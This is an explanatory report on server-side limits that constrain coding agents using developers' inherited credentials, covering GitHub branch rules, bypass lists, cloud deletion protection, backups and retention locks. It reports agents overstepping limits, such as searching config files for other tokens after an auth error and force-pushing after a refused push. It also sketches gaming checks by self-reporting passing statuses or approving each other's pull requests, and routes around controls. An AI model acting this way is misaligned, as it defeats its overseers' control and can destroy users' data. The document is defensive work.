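# Server-side limits on what a coding agent can do with a developer's credentials

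## What a server-side limit is, and three questions to ask of one

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on a computer. Developers usually start one on their own machine, and much of its work goes through outside services. These include a code host such as GitHub, which stores the project's repositories; a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs the project's servers and databases; and a package registry such as npm, which distributes the project's releases. Each service requires a credential before it does anything important. The agent rarely has its own, so it uses the developer's.

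A developer's laptop may hold a GitHub token in a configuration file, a cloud profile in the home directory and a still-active registry login. These are inherited credentials, meaning tokens, keys or signed-in sessions that belong to a developer and that an agent can use because it runs in the developer's environment. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, which proposes giving agents their own keys, classifies them all as bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them, from any machine. In one attack he reviews, malicious package versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. An older computer security term for this arrangement is ambient authority. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies the term to the add-ons that users install in agents, which get the full privileges of the process that runs them, with no separate authorization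 for each credential. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the agent itself, which on a personal laptop has the user's access, including secrets and logins.

Developers' credentials tend to be broad. AWS warns on its security blog that developers often give agents their own admin credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. Those permissions were meant for a person who would think before deleting anything. Intending to lend the agent only one credential doesn't help much either, because the agent may look for others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the company's own coding agent, describes an incident in which the agent hit an authentication error mid-task and then searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

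### The path of a delete request

Suppose the agent on this laptop decides an old repository is clutter and sends GitHub a request to delete it. GitHub first authenticates the request by checking whose token it carries. The token is the developer's, and nothing in it marks the agent as a separate party. Ganesan lists this as its own class of failure, in which services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its human's.

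Three further conditions decide the outcome, and GitHub documents all of them for this one call. The owner of the token must have admin access to the repository. The token must carry the right to delete, which means the "delete_repo" scope on a classic token, or write permission for "Administration" on the newer fine-grained type. And if an owner of the organization has barred members from deleting its repositories, a member gets the reply "403 Forbidden" even when the other two conditions hold. Otherwise the repository is gone. (GitHub does not document the order in which its servers test these things, but the order makes no difference to the result.)

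A short formula covers the whole path:

effective authority = (owner's rights AND token scope) − whatever a server-side rule denies

According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do only what both its owner's permissions and its scopes allow. For example, the scope for administering an organization gives no extra access to a developer who is not an owner there. A classic token reaches every repository its owner can reach, across all their organizations, while a fine-grained token can be limited to a few chosen repositories.

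Suppose the developer can read, push to and delete forty repositories, and the token allows reading and pushing for all forty. The agent can then read and push but not delete, because it has only the permissions that the developer and the token share. If a rule forbids direct pushes to the main branch in ten of the repositories, the agent can still read all forty and push to every other branch. The service gives the same response whatever the agent's instructions are, and whether the request came from a misunderstanding, a hidden instruction in a web page or a considered decision by the developer.

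AWS evaluates requests in a similar way, with more layers. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* says that when a resource has no policy of its own, a user in an organization's account may act on it only if three policies all allow it: the user's own policy, the service control policy (a ceiling the organization sets over its accounts) and the resource control policy (a similar ceiling attached to resources). If the resource does have its own policy, AWS takes the union of that policy's permissions and the user's within the same account, so the simple formula understates what the agent can do. In both cases, an explicit deny in any of these policies overrides every allow.

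The laptop also holds more than one credential, which the formula leaves out. GitHub enforces a token's scope on its own servers, so scope is a server-side limit too, but it restricts only that token. An agent that finds a second, broader token can use it to do things the first one's scope forbids. The agent can therefore do anything from this laptop that at least one of the credentials allows, and narrowing one of them may achieve little. The organization's ban on deletion, however, applies to a member's request no matter which of the member's tokens is used.

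### Where the check runs

A server-side limit is a rule that the receiving service enforces, no matter which program sent the request. A client-side check, such as an approval prompt or a list of forbidden commands, is a rule that the agent, its settings or the developer's machine enforces before a request goes out.

Deleting a GitHub repository shows both. On the website, a person has to click through two warnings and type the repository's name, according to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*. GitHub's command-line tool also asks for confirmation, but man.cx's *gh-repo-delete* lists a "--yes" option that skips it. A direct call to the programming interface (API) requires no confirmation. These warnings and prompts belong to particular clients, so an agent that uses another client doesn't encounter them. The organization's ban applies on all three routes. The PocketOS deletion, described later,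 also went through a direct API call.

Command rules have the same weakness, though it is less obvious. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code write rules that allow a command, require approval for it or deny it. Claude Code enforces these rules itself, so the model cannot choose to ignore them. But a rule for shell commands matches the text of the command, and different commands can start the same program. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A sandbox is a stronger limit. The University of Vermont explains to its users that the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox's file restrictions whatever the command does. But if a sandbox lets the agent reach GitHub with a valid token, it cannot control what GitHub does with the request.

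Client-side checks are still useful. Human approval is a weak one, since Anthropic found that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, on most plans, a classifier now reviews actions by default instead of the user. The company reports fewer harmful actions than under manual approval. In its earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Fifty-two is a small sample and Anthropic was testing its own product, but a check that stops four in five such actions is worth having. However, the classifier only reviews actions that pass through Claude Code, so it can't stop a different agent or a forgotten script from misusing the same token.

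Some rules are hard to place in either group. AWS runs its own servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents call outside tools, and these servers attach a marker to every request they pass on. An administrator can then write a policy that denies deletion to marked requests but not to the developer's own commands. But when the same agent runs an ordinary AWS command in a shell, the request arrives without the marker and the denial doesn't apply. AWS calls this a scope boundary. For these direct commands, it relies on narrow permissions, permission boundaries (a cap on what one role can do) and service control policies, which apply "regardless of how the agent reaches AWS". A rule that depends on the marker therefore doesn't meet the definition of a server-side limit, even though a server enforces it.

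When a developer and an agent share a role, a ceiling on that role restricts both, as AWS points out, so a developer who wants to delete a test database will be refused just as the agent would be. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues for deriving an agent's permissions from its task, so that an order to fix a failing test doesn't also grant write access to the release pipeline. That would avoid restricting the developer, but it requires a service that can tell the agent from the developer, and on this laptop the service receives only the developer's token.

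### Four kinds of limit

Server-side limits work in four ways. The service can refuse the call, as GitHub does when an organization has barred its members from deleting repositories. It can hold a change until someone other than its author approves it, as is usual when merging into a protected branch. It can let a deletion go ahead but keep it reversible for a time. Or it can keep a copy that nobody may delete or overwrite before a set date, so the data survives if someone deletes the original.

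Only refusing a call or requiring a second person's approval reduces the agent's effective authority. With a delay or a locked copy, the agent can still make the damaging call, and the limit only reduces the harm, which can still be considerable. Somebody has to notice the loss before the waiting period ends, and the application may be down until they have restored the data. The restored version may also be incomplete. GitHub can restore some deleted repositories within 90 days, but not their team permissions.

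### Three questions and a product

Does the limit cover the call that does the harm? Services attach their rules to particular calls, and a developer's credential usually permits many others. For example, a rule that stops an organization's members from deleting repositories doesn't stop an agent from overwriting a branch's history with a forced push, which is almost as bad for the people who lose their work.

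Can the same credential lift the limit? That depends partly on whose credential it is. GitHub's ban on deleting repositories is a checkbox in the organization's settings, and GitHub's *Setting permissions for deleting or transferring repositories* gives the steps for changing it. An ordinary member can't change it, but on an organization owner's laptop, an agent with access to the signed-in browser session could lift the ban and then delete the repository.

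Is the limit switched on? Karakun (2026) published a developer's account of an agent that pushed a deletion to his main branch. The developer recommends branch protection before any other safeguard, because it stops such a push at the remote whether it comes from him, an agent or a script. He had deliberately left his own branches unprotected because the projects were personal and he was the only one pushing.

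The answers combine into a rough estimate of how much harm these limits absorb:

share absorbed = covered × switched on × holds

Each factor after the first is a share of the harm counted by the one before it. "Covered" is the share of all harm by agents that comes through calls some server-side limit could stop or undo. "Switched on" is the share of covered harm that occurs where the limit is active. "Holds" is the share of that harm for which the limit works, meaning the agent's credential doesn't lift it and, if the limit is a delay, somebody notices in time.

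In an invented example, 50 out of 100 equally bad harms come through a call that a limit covers. The limit is on in 20 of those 50 cases and holds in 14 of those 20. The limits therefore stop only 14% of the harms (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14), although none of the three factors looks very low by itself. Switching the limits on everywhere would raise the total to 0.35 if the other two factors stayed the same. Even if the limits were always on and always held, the total couldn't exceed 0.5, the share of harms they cover.

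The multiplication is exact only if the shares are conditional in this way, and the available figures seldom are. A survey might find a limit active in 40% of all organizations, but the formula requires the share among places where agents do covered harm. Careful companies may both switch limits on and keep admin tokens off laptops, which would make the factors correlated. If 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 were three separate shares of all harms, with unknown overlap, the share absorbed could be anywhere between 0 and 0.4.

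One lost production database can do more harm than fifty mangled branches, so the shares should be weighted by damage where anyone has measured it. The shares also can't simply be added, because two limits that each absorb 14% absorb less than 28% together if they catch the same incidents. And a refused call doesn't always stop the agent. In Karakun's account, the remote rejected one of the agent's pushes, and the agent immediately retried with a plain forced push, which went through. Nothing was lost, because the push replaced only the agent's own earlier commit, but a tally of refusals would have counted the first rejection as a success.

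## Branch protection and required review on code hosts

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, stores a project's history as a series of saved changes, or commits. A branch is a named line of commits, and most projects keep their official version on a branch called main. Developers send commits to the server with a push. On most teams, they push to a side branch first and open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the commits before someone merges them into main. Git doesn't require these steps, so if main is unprotected, anyone with write access can push straight to it, as the agent in Karakun's account did.

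Branch protection is a set of conditions that GitHub's servers check before they change a named branch. GitHub has an older system, classic branch protection rules, and a newer one, rulesets, and a repository can use both at once. The two systems check much the same things and differ mostly in who is exempt. An agent with a developer's token gets any exemption the developer has.

### What GitHub checks

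By default, a new classic rule blocks only deletion of the branch and force pushes, which overwrite the branch's history, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. A ruleset also blocks both by default, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. An administrator has to switch on any other protection.

The most useful addition is required review, which makes GitHub accept changes to the branch only through a pull request approved by a set number of reviewers with write access. Trying to merge while a reviewer's objection is unresolved returns error GH006, "Protected branch update failed". A ruleset can also require a pull request but no approvals. That leaves a record of the change, but the agent can open and merge the pull request alone.

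Suppose an agent on Ana's laptop opens a pull request with her token, and her colleague Ben approves it. If the agent then pushes more commits to it, Ben's approval still counts by default, although he never saw the new commits. To prevent this, an administrator can have GitHub dismiss approvals whenever the proposed changes differ from what the reviewer approved, or can require that someone other than the last person to push approves the latest push. GitHub recommends the first setting for teams that worry about people slipping unapproved content into an approved pull request.

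Ben could instead request changes, which blocks the merge until he approves. But if he is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss his review. Ana has write access, so her agent could probably dismiss it, unless an administrator has restricted dismissals to particular people or teams.

A repository can contain a file named CODEOWNERS that assigns people or teams to paths, and GitHub then requests their review automatically. The request doesn't block a merge unless an administrator separately requires code-owner approval. One owner's approval is enough even when a file has several, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. GitHub reads the version of CODEOWNERS on the branch that the pull request would change, so an agent can't reassign a file and benefit from it in the same pull request. The agent could still edit CODEOWNERS in one pull request and the file in a second, so GitHub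 advises giving CODEOWNERS an owner of its own. GitHub also skips any line with invalid syntax, so a typing error can leave the paths on that line without their owner.

A status check is a result, usually from an automated test, that GitHub attaches to a commit. GitHub blocks a merge until every required check is successful, skipped or neutral. However, any person or integration with write access can set the state of any check, so an agent whose tests keep failing could report a success itself if its token allows it. To prevent this, an administrator can require a check to come from a specific GitHub App (an integration with its own identity).

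Administrators can also require signed commits, a successful deployment to a test environment or the resolution of every review comment, and they can make a branch read-only. In an organization's repositories, they can limit pushes to specific users, teams or apps, which still have to open a pull request if the rule requires one.

### Who is exempt

By default, classic rules don't apply to people with admin permissions on the repository. An organization can also create a custom role that lets people bypass branch protection without full admin rights. The "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" checkbox removes both exemptions, as GitHub explained when it introduced the role. In *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*, Kaschimer points out that in most small and medium teams the administrator is also a developer. He believes many teams never tick the box, but he gives no figures.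 A later section covers adoption.

GitHub (2021) added a list to classic rules of users and teams who may skip the pull-request requirement, but only for repositories that belong to an organization. Kaschimer also describes classic rules as exempting only administrators, which is out of date.

Administrators who edit a file on GitHub's website see a warning before they bypass a rule. GitHub (2023) added this warning and made a new branch the default choice for such edits. Previously, the website committed them straight to the protected branch without notice. An agent that works from a shell doesn't see this warning or the website's warnings about deleting a repository.

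In a ruleset, exemptions come from a bypass list. When a ruleset blocks force pushes, even an organization owner can't rename the default branch without permission to bypass the ruleset. According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, the list can include administrators, organization owners, everyone with the write or maintain role, teams and GitHub Apps. It can therefore be broader than the classic exemption, and if it includes the write role, the ruleset restricts hardly anyone who could otherwise push.

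An entry on the list can take one of three forms:

- "Always allow" lets the actor push directly to the branch.
- "For pull requests only" requires the actor to open a pull request, but the actor can then merge it without meeting the other rules.
- "Exempt", from GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025), skips enforcement silently. GitHub intends it for trusted automation, such as bots that migrate repositories. An ordinary bypass requires an explicit action and produces prominent audit signals.

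The exempt type is a poor choice for a developer who runs an agent, because the agent could break a rule without the developer or anyone else noticing.

GitHub defines all these exemptions by role, team, account or app, not by token, so an agent that pushes with an administrator's token should get the administrator's exemption. This is an inference, since GitHub's pages on branch rules don't discuss it. Using a token that can push code but can't change settings may not remove the exemption, because the agent only needs to push and the exemption comes from the administrator's role. It is safest to assume that it still applies.

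### One push with three tokens

An organization's repository has a ruleset that requires a pull request with one approval for changes to the main branch. An agent makes a commit and pushes it directly to main in three cases that differ only in who owns the token. Ana has the write role. Ben is an administrator of the repository. Chloe also has the write role, but she is the only entry on the ruleset's bypass list, where she is set to "Always allow".

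| Token's owner | Classic rule with default settings | Classic rule with bypassing disallowed | Ruleset that lists only Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (write) | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Ben (administrator) | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Chloe (write, on the bypass list) | Refused | Refused | Accepted |

The commit is identical in all nine cases. When GitHub rejects the push from Ana's agent, the agent can still push the commit to a side branch and open a pull request, which is the rule's purpose. With Ben's token and a classic rule with default settings, the same mistake reaches main immediately.

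If Chloe's entry were set to "For pull requests only", GitHub would refuse the direct push. Her agent would have to open a pull request, which would leave a record, but it could still merge that pull request without anyone else reviewing it.

According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, all applicable rulesets and classic rules are enforced together, and where they set different versions of a condition, GitHub uses the strictest. If this repository had both the default classic rule and the ruleset, GitHub should refuse all three pushes, because Ben is exempt only from the classic rule and Chloe only from the ruleset. An organization whose administrators run agents could therefore add a ruleset to cover the administrators its classic rules exempt, without editing each classic rule. Ben could still use his admin rights to edit rules set in the repository itself, which is covered in a later section.

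### Bypass lists with agents on them

Some coding agents act under their own identity instead of a developer's. Copilot coding agent (since renamed Copilot cloud agent), which GitHub hosts, commits under its own name and lists the person who assigned the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub can therefore apply a rule to Copilot but not to the developer, or vice versa.

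In November 2025 GitHub began letting administrators add Copilot coding agent to the bypass list of selected rulesets, which exempts the agent while the rules still apply to people. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* explains that Copilot couldn't always comply with a repository's rules. For example, it couldn't sign commits at the time. GitHub automatically disabled the agent in any repository with a rule it couldn't meet, so a team that required signed commits had to drop that rule to use the agent.

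The exemption was for compatibility, but it can easily become too broad because a bypass list applies to a whole ruleset. If one ruleset requires both signed commits and an approving review, a team that exempts Copilot because of the signatures also exempts it from the review. Teams can avoid this by putting the signature rule in its own ruleset. Copilot now signs all its commits, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), so teams that added the exemption because of signatures can remove it.

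In May 2026 GitHub also began to allow individual users on the bypass lists of repository-level rulesets. Administrators had been creating teams or roles just to exempt one person or service account. The new option can make exemptions narrower, since an administrator can exempt Chloe without exempting a whole role. But it also makes personal exemptions quicker to grant, and any agent that runs with Chloe's token inherits hers. If the exemption is for an automated job, a service account whose token stays off developers' laptops is a better choice.

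### Whose approval counts

Required review is supposed to bring in a second person, but GitHub can only check that the approval comes from a second account. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, the author of a pull request can't approve it. When the agent on Ana's laptop opens a pull request with her token, GitHub treats Ana as the author. This works well because a colleague still has to approve the agent's work, even if Ana wrote none of the code and reviewed all of it.

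Required review offers less protection if an agent can approve pull requests. Ana has write access, so her approval counts on a pull request from any other account. If her token allows the agent to submit reviews, the agent can approve Ben's pull request and GitHub will record the approval as Ana's. If Ben runs an agent too, the two agents could open and approve each other's pull requests without either developer looking at the code, and the approvals would count because both accounts have write access.

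Ana's agent could also push its own commits to a pull request that Ben opened and then approve the pull request, since Ben is still its author. Requiring the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it would stop this, but it wouldn't stop the two cooperating agents.

An agent may not need a colleague's account to get a change approved, because GitHub Actions, the service that runs a repository's automated jobs, can also submit approvals. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to prevent this, because a user could have Actions approve a change that no other user had reviewed. At the time, GitHub still counted these approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so an older organization should check its setting.

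GitHub handles the problem better for Copilot, because it records who gave Copilot the task. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve. GitHub can't apply the same restriction to an agent that runs on Ana's token, because it has no record that an agent was involved.

More recently, GitHub has begun to let software provide the approval openly. Copilot also reviews code, and until September 2026 its reviews never counted toward a required approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option, off by default and in public preview, that makes them count. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval. Where the option is on and the rule requires one approval, Ana's agent could open a pull request, get Copilot's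 approval and merge, with no person involved at any point. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own agent. The September announcement lists no exception for those pull requests, so a team that wants a person to approve them should leave the option off or require a second approval. (How well anyone reviews code written by agents is a separate question, for a later section.)

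### How GitLab differs

GitLab protects a repository's default branch from the start, according to its *Protected branches*, whereas on GitHub somebody has to create a rule. *Default Protected Branches*, a GitLab feature request, reports a customer's complaint that Maintainers, who hold one of the higher project roles, can still push directly to the protected branch. Nobody can delete a protected branch with Git commands, but a Maintainer can delete it on the website or through the API. The protection therefore wouldn't stop an agent with a Maintainer's token from deleting the branch through the API.

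When several rules match a branch, GitLab usually applies the most permissive one, while GitHub applies the strictest. GitLab's *Protection rules and permissions* gives the example of a group (GitLab's unit for a set of projects) that forbids force pushes to main. If a project's Maintainer adds a rule that allows them, GitLab allows them in that project. Code-owner approval is the exception, where the strictest rule applies. Adding a strict rule on GitLab is therefore usually not enough, and a team must tighten every rule that matches the branch.

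GitLab also blocks authors from approving their own merge requests by default, but a project can switch this off. Authors can override the block on a single merge request by editing its approval rule, unless the project prevents such edits. As on GitHub, people who add commits to someone else's merge request can approve it by default, but a separate setting prevents this.

GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* includes an option that addresses the identity problem more directly. It makes approvers authenticate again, with a password or through their company's single sign-on, before they approve. GitLab offers this as a form of electronic signature, and it should also stop an agent that has Ana's token but not her password from approving in her name. It would help less if the agent could use a browser that fills in her password.

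### What each plan includes

A team can use these rules only if its plan includes them. On GitHub's free plan, branch protection and rulesets work only in public repositories.

| GitHub plan | Rules on public repositories | Rules on private repositories | Limits on who may push | One ruleset for many repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | No | Only in an organization's public repositories | No |
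| Pro (personal) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise Cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Code-owner files follow the same split between public and private repositories. Kaschimer writes that rulesets are available on all plans, which is true only for public repositories. This limit affects people who are quite likely to run agents with few other safeguards, such as a solo developer with a private side project. On the free plan, that developer can't follow the advice in Karakun's account to protect the main branch first, and must pay, make the code public, or rely on client-side checks and backups.

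GitLab's free plan includes protected branches, but approvals on that plan are optional and developers can merge without them, according to GitLab's *Merge request approvals*. Requiring approval takes a Premium or Ultimate subscription.

### What stays open in the same repository

Suppose Ana's organization protects main with a ruleset that has an empty bypass list and requires one approval from a person. An agent with her token can still do a lot of damage in that repository.

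The agent can force-push to or delete any side branch that no rule covers. Those branches often hold unmerged work, and losing one in the middle of a task may be worse for a developer than a bad commit on main, which colleagues can revert. Rules can cover more branches by matching patterns in their names, but the patterns are easy to get wrong. On GitHub, `qa/*` matches `qa/foo` but not `qa/foo/bar`, because the asterisk doesn't match a slash.

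Classic branch protection also doesn't cover tags, the fixed names for single commits that projects use to mark releases. A ruleset can restrict who creates, moves or deletes tags, but it has to target them explicitly, so the ruleset on main doesn't protect them. Kaschimer suspects that most teams have left their release tags unprotected, and he thinks a tag ruleset gives the best return on effort of the changes he recommends. If a project publishes whatever carries a version tag, an agent that can create one may be able to start a release without touching main.

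Branch rules apply only to branches, tags and pushes, so an agent with sufficient rights can still close issues, edit their text or change the repository's settings. The rules also don't prevent it from deleting the whole repository, which is a separate call that the organization's ban on deletion blocks.

The least obvious gap is workflows, which are files of instructions for GitHub Actions. Depending on the configuration, a workflow may run with access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions, and many workflows run when someone pushes to a side branch. If Ana's token allows changes to workflow files, her agent could add or edit one on an unprotected branch and run it there, possibly with credentials that were never on Ana's laptop. Required review on main wouldn't prevent this, because the workflow would run before the review.

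GitHub treats its own agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor and by default holds workflows on Copilot's pushes until a person approves the run. It does neither for an agent using Ana's token. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators skip the approval for Copilot, with a warning about the risk.

A push ruleset can close part of this gap. It applies to every push to any branch of a private or internal repository, and can block commits that change files under given paths, including the workflow folder. GitHub offers push rulesets on the Team plan and above. The block also applies to people, so someone on the bypass list has to make every legitimate workflow change, preferably from a machine where no agent can use that person's token.

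## Deletion protection, delayed deletion and locked storage

Git gives every developer on a team a copy of the project's history, so if an agent damages a branch, a colleague can often restore it by pushing their own copy. Customer data in a production database or a bucket (a named container for files in cloud storage) exists only at the cloud provider unless someone has arranged for copies. An agent with a developer's cloud credential can sometimes delete those copies too.

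Cloud providers offer settings to protect against such losses, but most cover only one API call each, and an agent can damage a database through several others.

### Deletion protection on databases

Amazon's Relational Database Service (RDS) runs database servers, called instances, for its customers. Deletion protection is a flag on an instance. While the flag is on, AWS rejects every request to delete the instance, whether from the website, the command line or the API, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018). The website also makes users type "delete me" before it deletes an instance, but that check is only client-side.

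Amazon's serverless database, DynamoDB, has the same flag on each table. Cloud SQL, Google's counterpart to RDS, has one on each instance. Microsoft's Azure cloud uses a more general tool, a lock that an administrator can put on a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. The lock overrides users' permissions, and resources added to the group later inherit it, according to Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure*.

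| Setting | What the service refuses | What can still destroy data | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection | Deleting the instance | Commands sent to the database, such as DROP TABLE | On for instances created on the website, otherwise off |
| DynamoDB deletion protection | Deleting the table | Deleting the items in the table | Off |
| Cloud SQL deletion protection | Deleting the instance | Commands sent to the database; deleting backups; deleting the whole project | On for instances created on the website or with Terraform, otherwise off |
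| Azure delete lock | Deleting the resource through Azure's management API | Commands sent to the database; deletions through a storage service's own API | No lock |

AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* gives the defaults for RDS, and Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* gives those for Cloud SQL. Both services turn on deletion protection by default for databases created through their websites. A coding agent normally works from the command line, so a database it creates is more likely to start without protection.

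A read replica, which is a second server that keeps a live copy of the first, doesn't inherit deletion protection on Cloud SQL or on Azure's PostgreSQL service, so someone has to protect it separately. Microsoft's pages contradict each other about resource groups. Its documentation on locks says that a lock on one resource blocks deletion of the group that contains it, but Dhawan (2025), in *Prevent Accidental Deletion of an Instance in Azure Postgres*, says that a lock on the server doesn't stop deletion of an unlocked group. Locking the group as well prevents its deletion in either case.

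When deletion protection blocks a request to delete a DynamoDB table, the error message ends with "Disable deletion protection first", as an AWS support article shows. This helps a person who meant to delete the table, but an agent may treat it as the next step of its task. A later section covers whether the agent's credential allows that step.

### Why DROP TABLE still works

Cloud providers distinguish control-plane calls, which create, change or delete resources, from data-plane calls, which read or write the data inside them. Deletion protection on a database instance applies only to control-plane calls.

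If a file in the project folder on a developer's laptop contains the production database's address, user name and password, an agent that reads it can open an ordinary database connection and send commands in SQL, the language of relational databases. `DROP TABLE customers` removes the table and all its rows. `DELETE FROM customers`, without a condition, empties the table but leaves it in place. A migration, which is a script that changes the database's structure, may drop a column because the new code no longer uses it. These commands go straight to the database server and never pass through the API where AWS checks the deletion protection flag, so they can delete the customers' data while the instance keeps running with deletion protection on.

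Dhawan warns that a delete lock on Azure prevents deletion of the server but still lets database users drop tables, schemas or entire databases. Azure's stricter read-only lock blocks changes to a SQL server's settings but still lets users delete rows. Microsoft says the same of Cosmos DB, Azure's non-relational database.

File storage has the same gap as databases. In Azure, a lock blocks the control-plane call that deletes a shared folder, "File Shares - Delete", but not the data-plane call that also deletes it, "Delete Share". According to Google Cloud, deletion protection on Filestore, its file server, doesn't prevent anyone from deleting a file or backup or reverting to an old snapshot.

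DynamoDB's deletion protection flag works one level below the RDS flag. It protects the table itself, so it blocks the equivalent of DROP TABLE. An agent could still delete the table's items, individually or in batches.

The database's own permissions do limit SQL commands. The database server enforces them against every client, so they are also a server-side limit, and Dhawan recommends combining them with locks. A login that can only read and add rows can't drop a table. However, migrations need a login that can change tables, and a developer who runs migrations from a laptop keeps that login there. The server also can't distinguish a good migration from a bad one when the login permits both, so the team needs a backup to recover from a bad one.

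### What happens to the backups

RDS can make automated backups, which consist of regular snapshots and a log of the changes between them. A team can use these to restore the database to a chosen moment within a retention period, such as the last seven days. A manual snapshot is a single copy that someone requests, and it does not expire.

According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, deleting a database instance immediately removes its automated backups by default but leaves its manual snapshots alone. The call also takes a final snapshot by default, but the caller must either name it or explicitly skip it. AWS's sample request on the same page skips it. An agent that copies the sample, on an instance without deletion protection, would leave only the manual snapshots already taken. The loss at DataTalks.Club, covered in a later section, shows how much can depend on which backups survive.

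The program that deletes an RDS database also sets, in the same request, whether its automated backups are kept. Retained backups expire on their original schedule and RDS makes no new ones, so eventually none remain. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* therefore strongly recommends taking a final snapshot as well. One more command deletes the retained backups early, as AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* explains.

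Some copies may survive a deletion by luck. RDS keeps automated backups that were replicated to another AWS region, even when the caller discards the rest. If the database has a read replica in the same region, AWS turns the replica into an independent database. A replica doesn't help after DROP TABLE, because it runs the same command shortly afterwards. AWS says it "might be possible" for AWS Support to recover a deleted instance for up to six days.

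### Versioning and delayed deletion

File storage has better protection in the data plane, but Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) creates buckets without versioning by default. In such a bucket, a delete request removes a file permanently, according to AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects*. Overwriting a file also destroys its old contents.

With versioning on, S3 keeps a file's old contents as an earlier version when a program overwrites the file. An ordinary delete request only adds a delete marker, which hides the file from programs that request it by name until an administrator removes the marker. But a delete request that includes a version ID permanently deletes that version. Versioning therefore protects well against a careless delete or overwrite, but less well against an agent that sets out to remove the bucket. AWS deletes only empty buckets, so the agent would have to permanently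 delete every version first.

A further setting, MFA (multi-factor authentication) delete, blocks that route. AWS explains that with it on, only the root user, the account's original login, can permanently delete a version or change the bucket's versioning, and the request must include a six-digit code from a separate device. An agent with a developer's ordinary credential can't meet either condition. The setting is inconvenient because, according to AWS's *Configuring MFA delete*, only the root user can enable it, it can't be enabled on the website, and it doesn't work alongside lifecycle rules, which teams use to delete old versions automatically.

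Google Cloud Storage instead delays deletion by default. Each new bucket gets a soft-delete policy that keeps deleted files for seven days, according to Google Cloud. An administrator can extend this to up to 90 days or turn it off by setting it to zero. Seven days is enough time to notice the loss of a file that the application needs every hour, but it may be too short for an archive that an accountant opens once a quarter. Railway, a hosting company, has also moved to delayed deletion, as a later section explains.

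Files deleted while soft delete is on can still be restored after it is turned off, according to Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete*. If an agent empties a bucket and then turns soft delete off, the team can restore everything until the original retention period ends. But if the agent turns it off first and waits half a minute for the change to take effect, the deletions are permanent.

According to Google Cloud, a deleted bucket restored from the command line comes back empty, and the team must restore its files separately. The restore fails if a new bucket now has the same name. Soft delete can't recover anything in a deleted project.

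### Retention locks

A retention lock prevents stored data from being deleted or overwritten before a set date. S3 offers this as an optional feature called Object Lock, which requires versioning. Each locked version of a file has a date, and until then S3 returns a "403 Forbidden" error for any attempt to delete that version permanently. An ordinary delete request still adds a marker that hides the file, so an agent can take an application down by hiding the files it needs, although the data is safe.

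AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes:

- In governance mode, a user with a special bypass permission can delete a locked version or shorten its lock by adding a particular header to the request.
- In compliance mode, nobody can do either, including the root user. Nobody can switch the version to the weaker mode, and the only way to delete it early is to delete the whole AWS account.

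Governance mode is weaker because anyone with the right permission can lift the lock, and an agent inherits the developer's permissions. A role with full rights over S3 includes the bypass permission, so an agent using an administrator's role needs only to add the bypass header to its request. The S3 website is riskier than the command line because it sends this header by default, so an administrator's deletion succeeds there. A command-line program has to add it explicitly.

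Object Lock also offers legal holds, which have no end date. Any user with permission to place a hold can also remove it, so against an agent using inherited credentials, a legal hold is closer in strength to governance mode than to compliance mode.

A bucket's default retention period runs from the moment each version is created, so a fixed lock can expire while the file is still in use. Under a 30-day default, a photograph that a customer uploaded in January has no lock by March, even if the application still displays it. AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) describes an option that can solve this. An administrator puts an event hold on a file and sets a duration, such as 30 days. The file stays locked while the hold is on and for 30 days after someone releases it. AWS suggests using this as a recovery window after accidental deletion or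 ransomware. If the hold is in compliance mode, an agent that can release it still can't delete the file until the 30 days have passed.

A lock can also be too strong. Any user allowed to set a retention period can extend one, so an agent could mistakenly lock a large amount of useless data in compliance mode for decades. A bucket policy can prevent this by setting a maximum retention period.

Google's Bucket Lock and Azure's immutable storage also have a trial state and a permanent one, and neither feature is on by default. On Google Cloud, an administrator can shorten or remove a bucket's retention policy until someone locks the policy, which is irreversible. Azure's time-based policies run from one day to 400 years, according to Microsoft. They start unlocked, and Microsoft recommends locking them within about 24 hours. Once a policy is locked, an administrator can lengthen the period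 but not shorten it.

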